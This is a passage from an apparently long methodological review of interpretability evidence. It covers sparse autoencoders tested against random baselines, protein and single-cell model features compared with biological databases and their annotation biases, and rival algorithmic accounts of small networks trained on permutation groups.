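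When all the planted directions were equally common, three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a feature with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. TopK allows exactly 20 active features on every input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves an SAE fewer ways to reconstruct the activations from the wrong features.

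In a more realistic version, the most common directions occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, so explained variance did not show which design had recovered more.

These percentages count rare and common directions equally. Korznikov and colleagues report that the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions. Given the frequencies they used, the most common 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 59% of all the planted activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Measured by activity, TopK missed very little, while the other designs still missed a great deal.

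The artificial data may also be more crowded than a real network. It has 20 active features per 100 dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, or about 7 per 100. But real features are correlated, which should make them harder to separate. On a second artificial test that includes correlations, TopK was again the best design. Its average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the number of active features, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

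### Partly random SAEs on a real model

In their second study, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and compared them with three partly random versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when each feature should fire.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
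- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each feature. The SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.

The four tests were explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and then used each description to sort 100 texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. For probing, they picked the best single feature for each label. For causal editing, they copied feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

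In the abstract, the partly random versions come close to full training not only on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) but also on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single partly random version did this well on everything. These are the scores for the BatchTopK design, with the better of two random starting points for each version:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
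|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing scores need a different baseline. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder, trained on the language model Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE on that model scored only 0.527. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore much closer to failure than to the fully trained SAE's 0.72.

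The interpretability result is also less surprising given that whether someone can describe a feature depends on when it fires, which the SAE could still learn in both frozen-decoder versions. The frozen encoder is the only version with random firing patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Matches with Swiss-Prot labels also depend on where a feature fires, so the frozen encoder would be the most relevant of the three controls for a protein SAE.

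The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically reach only about 0.09. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a good deal about Gemma's features, although not their exact directions. Korznikov and colleagues also raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.3. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This result is better evidence for their argument, because the decoder directions could move much less during training.

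Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs for each version, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest. Training the directions therefore improves the scores, but often by so little that a high score is poor evidence that the SAE found the right directions. A high probing score is especially weak evidence because probing picks the best of 73,728 features for each label.

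On Gemma, partly random versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified setting. But if these tests can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, similar scores on them can't show that TopK failed to find Gemma's features, so the conclusion doesn't follow. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general, and the evidence supports that more limited claim.

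### Where RumiFold's labelled features come from

Protein models seem to give a much clearer result. In *RumiFold*, 13.7% of learned features received a label, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. However, a feature gets a label only if it predicts that label on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary does, which keeps the untrained rate low. The learned features had to meet the same standard, so the result still shows that they match better, but the twelvefold difference might shrink with a fixed cut-off such as an F1 of 0.5.

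The untrained dictionary also can't show whether RumiFold's own training produced the matches, because it reads the activations of the same trained model. A more useful comparison is with RumiFold's input. RumiFold doesn't receive a protein as a plain sequence but as activations from ESM-C, which is already a trained protein model. The study includes an SAE trained directly on that input, and two trained on RumiFold before and after it learned to predict Gene Ontology terms. The last three columns give the number of labels that have a dedicated feature:

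| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

RumiFold has a smaller share of features labelled with known biology than its ESM-C input does, but it has dedicated features for more functional sites. Most of the labelled features in the ESM-C input detect protein families, and many features can match the same family. The share of labelled features can therefore fall even as the model learns more about the sites that biologists care about.

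*RumiFold* attributes the additional site features to learning to fold. That may be right, but the model had also been trained to name functional residues before the first of its two SAEs was trained. Some of the new features may exist because the model had learned from similar labels, in which case the match isn't independent evidence.

The same study makes a cleaner comparison using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compute its attention weights. Some residues are far apart in the protein chain but touch once it folds. After folding training, 39 of the model's 1,152 heads predicted these contacts with a score above 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the same network was given the same proteins with the trained adapters switched off, its best head scored only 0.67. This difference rules out the input and the architecture as the source of the match, although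 it is unsurprising in a model trained to predict structures.

### Why the contrast is sharper in proteins

Random networks may preserve the information in individual tokens but lose information that depends on how tokens fit together. A reader can often infer a text's topic, its language and the writer's attitude from a single English word. But there are only 20 standard amino acids, so knowing that a residue is a histidine reveals very little about its function.

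Suppose a label marks one residue in a thousand, always a histidine, and histidines make up 2% of all residues. A feature that fires on every histidine and nothing else would fire on all the labelled residues, but only 5% of histidines would carry the label. Its F1 would be about 0.1, far below the usual cut-off of 0.5. For the F1 to reach 0.5, a third of all histidines would have to carry the label. In a language model, by contrast, a feature for the word "dentist" could identify biographies of dentists quite well.

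Several results fit this explanation. In Simon and Zou's shuffled ESM-2, only the amino acid labels survived, and amino acids are the model's tokens. The features in the random Pythia models mostly responded to one token or a few. Random layers preserved most of the information about where places are, which was already in the embeddings. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The position on a chessboard depends on all the moves so far, so you can't work it out from the latest move alone.

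Heap and colleagues explain the chess result differently. They suggest that useful concepts in language are rare, which helps an SAE find them even in a random network, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare. But rarity alone can't be enough, because binding sites are also rare and no feature in the shuffled ESM-2 matched one.

Part of the contrast may also come from the scoring. Simon and Zou compared features with a fixed list of labels, while Heap and colleagues let a language model write whatever description fitted best. If someone applied the second method to the shuffled ESM-2, its glycine features would probably get the description "fires on glycine" and a nearly perfect score. The protein results would then look much like the language results. Karvonen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the trained language model had a clear lead on sparse probing, which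 uses fixed labels.

The single-token explanation doesn't by itself account for why scores differed more between random and trained models at small Pythia sizes than at large ones, since the text was the same. The support for it is also indirect, because these studies didn't sort their labels by how much a single token reveals.

### A result that could settle the dispute

An experiment could sort the labels in advance and use the same procedure for a protein model and a language model:

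1. Choose labels that range from easy to hard to read from individual tokens. For proteins, these could run from amino acids, through disulfide bonds (which always involve the amino acid cysteine), to binding sites. For text, they could run from the topic to whether a word is inside a quotation that began several sentences earlier.
2. Measure how well a simple classifier predicts each label from the current token alone, and from a count of all the tokens in the sequence.
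3. Train SAEs on the trained network and on many random ones with weights of the same size, and match their features to the labels by the same fixed rule.
4. For each label, calculate the trained network's lead over the random ones, and compare it with how well the simple classifier did.

The token counts matter because a random network can still pass information between positions. A random language model might therefore represent that a text mentions teeth several times, even at a token unrelated to teeth.

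If the trained network's lead over random ones grew as the labels became harder for the simple classifier, in both proteins and text, a match with a binding site would be good evidence that the network had learned something. The defenders of matching would then be right about the labels that interest them most, and the sceptics' examples would apply mainly to easy labels. If random networks matched the hard labels almost as often as trained ones, the sceptics would be right even about binding sites, and Simon and Zou's shuffled network would look like an exception.

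Researchers could also score the same features with free descriptions to see how much of the present disagreement comes from the method. If the random protein networks then scored nearly as high as the trained one, researchers would have good reason to stop using description scores as evidence of learning in either field.

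## Whether simpler properties or uneven records explain the agreement

If a trained network matches known biology and random networks don't, the trained network has learned something, but perhaps not the mechanism the match suggests. A network that links a transcription factor to one of its known targets may have learned only that both genes are very active. The database used for comparison can also create agreement, because biologists study some genes far more than others and infer many labels from the same patterns that a network learns.

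### Attention weights and the effects of knockdowns

Geneformer's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on one gene when it processes another, seem to offer a direct way to find out which genes control which. A researcher can combine the weights from many cells into a score for each pair of genes and read high scores as regulatory links. In February 2026, Kendiukhov compared such scores with the TRRUST database. The best of Geneformer's 18 layers had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a pair listed in TRRUST outscored an unlisted pair 75% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Attention matched the database better than correlation between the genes' activity, which gave 0.65.

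Kendiukhov then tested whether attention predicts which genes change when experimenters knock down another gene. For each of 280 knockdowns in K562 leukaemia cells, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with the knocked-down gene and checked whether the genes that changed were near the top. He used layer 13, which he had chosen using brain tissue before looking at these data. Its attention scores had an AUROC of 0.704, almost the same as correlation's 0.703. Layer 15 did slightly better (0.743), but correlation did better than layer 15 in an experiment that activated genes rather than suppressing them.

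Much simpler predictors beat both. On 151 knockdowns, Kendiukhov ranked genes by how much their activity varied between untreated cells, which gave an AUROC of 0.881. Average activity gave about 0.84, and the dropout rate (the share of cells in which measurements miss the gene) gave about 0.81. The variance ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters knock down, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. It still predicted the changes far better than attention did.

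One ranking can work for so many knockdowns partly because of how researchers measure change. Kendiukhov counted a gene as changed only if its activity shifted by a minimum amount, which is hard to establish for a gene that is barely active. Some genes also change under nearly any condition. *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)* describes an earlier analysis of 635 comparisons between groups of human samples. Genes related to sex, inflammation and the material between cells often changed whatever was being compared, while housekeeping genes, which maintain basic cell functions, rarely did.

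To find out whether attention adds anything to these properties, Kendiukhov trained a model on variance, average activity and dropout rate, and tested it on knockdowns it hadn't seen. The data contained 559,720 pairs of a knocked-down gene and another gene, and the second gene had changed in 2.8% of them. The three properties alone gave an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The change stayed close to zero when he also held out the target genes and when he used a more flexible model.

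This is the study's strongest evidence against reading attention as a map of regulation. However, most genes that change after a knockdown are probably not direct targets of the suppressed gene, but change because something else changed first. Attention could therefore contain some information about direct targets and still add almost nothing to a prediction of all the genes that change.

### Correcting for the properties of single genes

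The knockdown results don't explain why attention matches TRRUST in the first place. Kendiukhov investigated this with residualization, which removes whatever simple properties can predict:

1. Train a model to predict a pair's attention score from the activity statistics of its genes.
2. Apply the model to pairs that it wasn't trained on, and subtract the predicted score from the real one.
3. Calculate the AUROC against TRRUST again, using only the remainder.

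In layer 13, residualization lowered attention's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. Since guessing gives 0.5, this removed about 76% of the above-chance agreement. Correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

Another of Kendiukhov's analyses seems to contradict this. When he controlled for the correlation between the two genes in each pair, attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST. On this evidence, co-expression explains very little of the match, although the study's title says that attention captures co-expression. Most of the match comes from properties of the individual genes, such as how much their expression varies, as Kendiukhov acknowledges in the supplement.

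Residualization may also remove too much. A gene may vary more between cells because many transcription factors control it. Subtracting everything that variance predicts would then remove part of the regulatory signal too. Simple properties could therefore explain 76% of the agreement, but some of that share may reflect real regulation.

A second correction deals with transcription factors that have many known targets. In one data set, Kendiukhov could test 61 known pairs, of which 37 involved three factors, including 18 for GATA1. If a method scores every GATA1 pair highly, it will rank all 18 known targets highly without distinguishing them from any other gene.

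A degree-preserving null shows how much agreement arises this way. It rewires the known links at random but keeps each factor's number of targets and each target's number of factors (their degrees). For correlation scores, the AUROC was 0.76 with the real links and 0.69 with the rewired ones, so about three quarters of the above-chance agreement did not depend on which factor controls which target. For attention in K562 cells, the AUROC was 0.66 with the real links and 0.63 with the rewired ones, so even less of the agreement depended on the actual pairs.

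Kendiukhov used propensity matching on the knockdown data. He used the three simple properties to estimate how likely each gene was to change, then compared each gene that did change with five that didn't but had similar estimates. Attention's AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.609, and adding attention to the simple properties again didn't improve prediction.

These two results are hard to reconcile. If the matching had been perfect, the simple properties would have had no predictive power, and a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should have improved prediction. One possible reason is that the matched genes still differed in their simple properties. Another is that attention scores may be generally higher for some knocked-down genes than for others, which would make them hard to use in a single model for all knockdowns. In that case, the earlier change of −0.0004 would also understate how much predictive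 information attention contains.

### Removing the heads that match best

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each one matched TRRUST. He removed the best-matching heads and measured how well attention still predicted the effects of knockdowns. The AUROC before any removal was 0.704:

| Heads removed | Best-matching heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
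| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Removing 20 random heads did significant damage, while removing the 20 best-matching heads did not. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory are less important than random ones. But the largest drop was only 0.007, and removing 50 random heads had almost no effect. The result may depend mostly on which heads were in the random sample.

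The position of the heads is a bigger problem. The starting value of 0.704 is the AUROC of attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also measured the effect of each removal in layer 13, removing anything from a later layer could not have changed the result, because information passes through the layers in one direction. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly the same. The match with TRRUST is generally stronger in late layers, so many of the best-matching heads are probably too late to affect layer 13, while random heads come from the whole network.

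In the same study, however, making the attention of the ten best-matching heads uniform changed Geneformer's output about 23 times as much as doing this to ten random heads. Kendiukhov reports this to show that the intervention worked. Although it doesn't show that Geneformer uses the best-matching heads to represent regulation, it also suggests that the model relies on them more than on random ones. The ablation therefore adds little to the case against attention, which rests mainly on the simple properties.

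### The cells in which attention did better

In RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, attention clearly beat correlation. Kendiukhov had data on more than 1,100 knockdowns in these cells, so chance is an unlikely explanation. He then applied the same corrections:

| | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
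| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention after matching | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Correlation after matching | 0.574 | 0.561 |
| Above-chance signal that residualization removed from attention | 76% | 88% |

Matching reduced attention's lead over correlation in RPE1 cells from 0.089 to 0.007. Most of the lead therefore seems to arise because attention follows the simple properties more closely than correlation does. The lead also depended on which genes Kendiukhov ranked. For 418 of the knockdowns, correlation led by 0.024 when he ranked about 3,300 genes, but attention led by 0.168 when he ranked only the 2,000 most variable.

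Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, so it doesn't show that any score for pairs of genes could have beaten the simple properties. A fairer test might be to predict, for each target gene, which knockdowns change it. The target's variance is the same for every knockdown, so variance alone would score exactly 0.5. Researchers would still have to adjust for knockdowns that disturb the whole cell, but a score that predicted the right knockdowns after that adjustment would contain information about specific pairs.

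### Genes that match almost anything

Databases have the same problem that GATA1 creates in TRRUST, because some genes carry far more labels than others. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, call such genes multifunctional and measure this with a score:

multifunctionality of a gene = Σ 1 ÷ (genes in the group × genes outside it), summed over every Gene Ontology group that contains the gene

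They ranked all human genes by this score and used that single ranking to predict the members of 10,127 Gene Ontology groups, with an average AUROC of 0.90. They point out that this is circular because they calculated the score from the same groups. But the ranking also worked on gene sets from other sources. It predicted candidate genes for Alzheimer's disease with an AUROC of 0.78, while a machine-learning method that used protein interactions reached 0.74.

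Gillis and Pavlidis then examined the common practice of predicting a gene's function from the genes it is linked to. A standard method applied to a network of human protein interactions predicted Gene Ontology groups with an average AUROC of 0.70. Ranking proteins only by their number of interaction partners gave 0.63. Almost two thirds of the above-chance performance therefore required no information about which proteins interact with which.

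A high AUROC was also a poor guide to which predictions depended on the network. The real network scored 0.67 for one group, better than practically all of 1,000 random networks in which each gene kept its number of links. It scored 0.78 for another group, but about 3.5% of the random networks did as well, so the higher score was weaker evidence that the predictions depended on the network.

Annotation bias can inflate the enrichment of a sparse autoencoder feature in the same way. Suppose a label covers 1% of all genes but 3% of well-studied ones, and a feature's top 20 genes are all well studied. The standard formula uses the 1% rate and gives a chance of about one in 1,000 that at least three of the 20 carry the label. At the 3% rate, the chance is about one in 48. Well-studied genes have more labels of almost every kind, so this bias affects much of the database. Across 1,000 such labels,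 a meaningless feature would have at least three matching genes for about 21 labels, instead of the one expected from the formula.

Using only the genes in the network's input as the background set removes part of this bias, but biologists have studied some of those genes more than others. A better null would shuffle the labels so that every gene keeps its number of labels and every label keeps its number of genes. Kendiukhov's atlas of features in single-cell models doesn't report such a comparison, so we don't know how many of its labels would remain under this null.

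Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether the top-ranked genes, such as the inflammation gene TNF, have unusually many functions or have only been studied more. If TNF does take part in many processes, a feature that fires on it may be labelled correctly, and the stricter null could reject a true match. Even then, a match that depends on TNF would be weak evidence for any one process, because TNF would also have supported many others.

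Labels also reflect the interests of the people who assign them. Gaudet and Dessimoz (2017), in *Gene Ontology*, compare two groups that annotate mouse proteins. One had made 1,170 annotations from mutant animals for embryonic development in the womb, and the other had made four. A feature for this process could therefore match one group's records but not the other's.

Even a single article can create agreement between a feature and a known label. Gaudet and Dessimoz report that annotations from the same article are much more similar than annotations from different ones, and that up to a quarter of annotations may come from articles that each covered more than 100 proteins. If one such article supplied the label for all of a feature's top genes, the match may reflect what its researchers chose to measure. Counting the articles that supplied the matching labels, as well as the genes, can check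 for this.

### When the labels come from the same patterns

Experiments support only a small share of the Gene Ontology's annotations, which numbered more than 210 million by 2017. Curators and software supply many of the others by copying labels between proteins with similar sequences. Gaudet and Dessimoz found that related genes have much more similar labels when the labels come from software than when they come from experiments, as one would expect if the software copies labels between relatives.

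Swiss-Prot also contains labels that curators copied from similar proteins, so a few experiments can look like hundreds of confirmations. Suppose biologists have located the active site in two members of a family of 200 enzymes, and a rule copies the label to the other 198. A feature that activates on the family's sequence pattern will match all 200 labels, but only two of those matches are supported by an experiment.

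The copied labels can even give a biologically correct feature a lower score than a wrong one. Suppose 30 of the 200 proteins have lost their active site during evolution, but the rule labels them anyway. A feature that responds to the whole family would have an F1 of 1. A feature that responds only to working active sites would fire on 170 proteins, which gives a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92.

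Gaudet and Dessimoz describe one such protein, STRADA. Its sequence resembles that of a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins), but experiments show that it lacks this activity. Curators recorded this with an explicit negative label. For a less familiar protein, nobody may have checked whether it has the activity its sequence suggests.

A similar problem arises when findings about single-cell models are checked against databases that use gene activity as evidence. STRING, a database of links between proteins, combines laboratory experiments, text mining, co-expression and other sources into one score for each link. Kendiukhov found that attention in Geneformer's first layer matched high-scoring STRING links with an AUROC of 0.64, and interprets this as a sign that early layers represent interactions between proteins. But Geneformer also learned from gene activity,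 so if co-expression contributed to the STRING scores, some of the agreement could arise because both draw on the same kind of data.

Correlation in the K562 cells matched STRING less well, with an AUROC of 0.56, but this doesn't rule out co-expression as the explanation. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells, and genes can be active together across many tissues without being strongly correlated in one cell line. A more convincing test would repeat the comparison using only the links that STRING bases on laboratory experiments.

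Kendiukhov did run a test like this on TRRUST, where some entries may also have started as observations of co-expression. He kept only the 58% of pairs for which TRRUST records whether the transcription factor activates or represses its target, because establishing this usually takes more direct evidence. The overall AUROC fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.736, and the average per factor barely changed. Circular entries therefore probably don't explain most of the agreement, although only 33 known pairs remained in the test.

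### When a true feature has no label to match

Gaps in a database cause the opposite error. If a feature fires on a real binding site that nobody has labelled, the standard scores count this as a mistake. Suppose a feature detects every binding site of one kind and never fires anywhere else, but the database has labels for only a share c of the sites. Its recall is 1 and its precision is c, so

F1 = 2c ÷ (1 + c)

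This perfect feature has an F1 of 0.75 when 60% of the sites are labelled. If fewer than a third are labelled, its F1 falls below 0.5, and it would not count as a match under the usual cut-off.

When a database doesn't list a function for a protein, a researcher can rarely tell from the database whether biologists looked for the function and didn't find it or never looked. Gaudet and Dessimoz report that fewer than 1% of the experimental annotations in UniProt's collection record that a protein lacks a function. Such negative results are hard to establish and hard to publish.

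The gaps are also uneven, so they penalise some features more than others. A feature for a well-studied process in human cells will look better than an equally accurate feature for an obscure process in soil bacteria. Mubeen and colleagues also note that databases may draw the boundaries of a pathway arbitrarily, so a feature for a real process could lie across two entries and match neither well.

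To estimate how many matches are hidden by missing labels, researchers can delete some of the existing labels at random and repeat the analysis, a method Gaudet and Dessimoz call thinning. If deleting a fifth of the labels removes half of the matches, the labels already missing probably hide many others. Random deletion will underestimate the problem for neglected proteins, because the real gaps are concentrated among them. Researchers can also repeat the comparison on successive database releases to see whether the feature's score rises as labels are added.

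### Labels that didn't exist yet

Annotation bias and copied labels make a meaningless feature more likely to match, while missing labels make a real one less likely to match. A researcher can't tell from an F1 of 0.6 how much each has contributed. Labels that curators add later can help separate these effects. The researcher would freeze the network, the SAE, the features' names and a list of predictions, then wait for new labels. CAFA, a recurring competition in predicting protein function, works this way, scoring teams' predictions on annotations that accumulate after they submit.

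Although new labels can't have influenced the choice of feature, they don't remove every bias, because biologists continue to study famous genes and curators continue to copy labels. The researcher should therefore count only labels based on new experiments and compare the feature with simpler predictors:

| Possible explanation for the original match | Expected result on new experimental labels |
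|---|---|
| The feature follows a simple property, such as variance | It does no better than a ranking by that property |
| The feature fires on well-studied genes | It beats random guessing but not a ranking by the number of earlier labels |
| The feature and the labels follow the same sequence pattern | It succeeds on typical members of a family but also fires on members that have lost the function |
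| The database used the same kind of data as the network | It predicts new co-expression links but not links from other experiments |
| The feature is right and the database was incomplete | Its apparent mistakes gain the label more often than similar unlabelled proteins do |

For the last comparison, suppose a feature fires on 200 unlabelled proteins, and 12 of them gain the predicted label within three years. That is only 6%, but most of the 200 will not have been tested in that time. If two of 200 equally well-studied proteins from the same families gained the label, the proteins the feature fired on would have gained it six times as often. That would be good evidence that many of the feature's apparent mistakes were gaps in the record.

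Researchers also have to check why a label is new. Gaudet and Dessimoz report that one Gene Ontology term lost about 2,500 annotations in November 2011 because the consortium removed a link between two terms. Restoring such a link would create thousands of new labels without any new experiments. A label predicted by another neural network wouldn't help validate a finding either, since both networks may have learned the same pattern.

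A quicker alternative to waiting years is to use existing evidence of a completely different kind. Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases*, ran a competition in which teams searched gene networks for modules, or groups of closely connected genes. The organisers hid the genes' names so that teams couldn't favour well-known genes. They then scored the modules using 180 genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for DNA variants more common in people with a given disease or trait. These studies had played no part in building the networks, and the organisers reserved some for the final scores.

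An interpretability researcher could test the top genes of a feature in a single-cell model in the same way. Association studies cover obscure genes as well as well-studied ones, and their results don't depend on anyone having labelled a gene. The researcher would still have to compare the feature's genes with others that are equally variable and active, in case disease variants tend to lie near such genes. Even then, a positive result would show that the feature's genes are related to a disease, but it wouldn't confirm the particular process the feature is named after.

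## Whether a different mechanism would agree equally well

A match can pass every check described so far and still identify the wrong mechanism, because another mechanism might predict the same evidence. Two teams trained small networks with the same design on the same mathematical task and matched them to different algorithms. Alternatives should be easiest to rule out in this setting, because researchers know the task completely and can test every possible input.

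### Two algorithms for combining permutations

The networks received two permutations, a and b, and had to output ab, the permutation that results from doing b and then a. A permutation is a way of rearranging a set of objects. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, where a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo.

The two algorithms are easier to follow on S₃, the six permutations of three objects. If the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it alone. Each permutation therefore corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such a set of matrices is a representation, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations.

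Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks work with these matrices:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is called the trace.

If c is the right answer, undoing it leaves the triangle where it started, and the trace is 2. The trace is 0 if a reflection is left over and −1 if a rotation is left over, so the right answer gets the highest score.

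Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed an algorithm that doesn't use matrices. It answers questions such as "does ab move object 1 to position 2?" Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. A neuron's first input is the value of the position from which a moves an object to position 2. Its second is minus the value of the position to which b moves object 1, and the neuron adds the two. If b moves object 1 to position 3 and a moves the object there to position 2, the inputs are −2 and 2, which add to zero. The sum is zero only when the answer is yes.

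These networks use ReLU neurons, which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative sums. If either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves object 1 to position 2. Nine such questions are enough for S₃, and 25 for S₅.

All the permutations that move an object from position 3 to position 2 give the neuron the same input. They form a coset, which is a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) shifted by one fixed permutation. Here the subgroup consists of the permutations that leave one particular object in place.

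### Why the early evidence fitted both

Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs of a network trained on S₅. The same two representations accounted for almost all of its input weights. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the matrix of ab in the larger representation, the network's loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

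Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets helped explain the neuron's activity, usually almost perfectly. When they removed the neurons that didn't follow cosets, 126 of the 128 S₅ networks kept the same accuracy.

These results don't conflict, because the same neurons can have both properties. Each team showed that the structure it had found was essential to the network, but ablation couldn't settle the dispute because removing one structure also removes the other. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices of ab from the neurons with almost no error, but this doesn't show that the network computed them by multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of such multiplication, except in a one-dimensional representation where the matrices are just 1 and −1.

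Stander and colleagues also made a series of targeted changes to their networks, and the results agreed with the coset algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to zero after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The accuracies were nearly the same:

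| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set of weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues called this a very strange property that the representation algorithm doesn't predict. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which makes an already accurate network more confident. The changes were worth making because they could have refuted the coset algorithm. But a network that can't use the algorithm gives the same results, so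 the likelihood ratio in favour of the coset algorithm is close to 1.

### A third account of the same neurons

Wu and colleagues noticed that the numbers the neurons assign to positions come from measuring how far along a line through the centre of the triangle each corner lies. The three measurements add up to zero, as 2, 0 and −2 do. In many networks, all the neurons for one representation use the same line. The coset algorithm would also work with 10, 3 and 1, so it doesn't explain why the networks use numbers that add up to zero. For S₅, the triangle's corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The matrices only rearrange these points, and Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set.

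This explains what both teams saw. A neuron that assigns numbers to corners has the same input for every member of a coset. Since the numbers are positions along a line, one can also calculate them from the matrix entries. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set.

The ρ-set account also makes different predictions from the representation algorithm about wrong answers. You can reach any answer c by doing b, then some extra move, then a. For the right answer, there is no extra move. Applying both formulas to S₃, with the numbers 2, 0 and −2, gives these scores:

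| Extra move | Score from the trace | Penalty in the ρ-set account |
|---|---|---|
| None (the right answer) | 2 | 0 |
| Swap the corners numbered 2 and 0, or 0 and −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap the corners numbered 2 and −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Rotate the triangle | −1 | 4 |

The trace is the same for all three swaps, but under the ρ-set account they can't all have the same value, whichever line the network uses, because three points on a line can't all be the same distance apart. Chughtai and colleagues treated the 15% of output variation that the traces didn't explain as noise, since removing it did no harm. If the ρ-set account is right, part of that 15% should follow a pattern researchers could calculate in advance from the input weights.

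The account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, a difference that dimension can't explain. The smallest ρ-set for the common one has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten points and needs 100. This supports the account, but only modestly, because Chughtai and colleagues had already published how often networks learn each one.

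### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by asking how much of a network's accuracy each could guarantee without running the network on every input:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly, using the trained network's weights as a guide.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the trained network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones.
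4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The trained network must be right on all of them.

In the ρ-set account, the lead is the same for every input, so a single calculation covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

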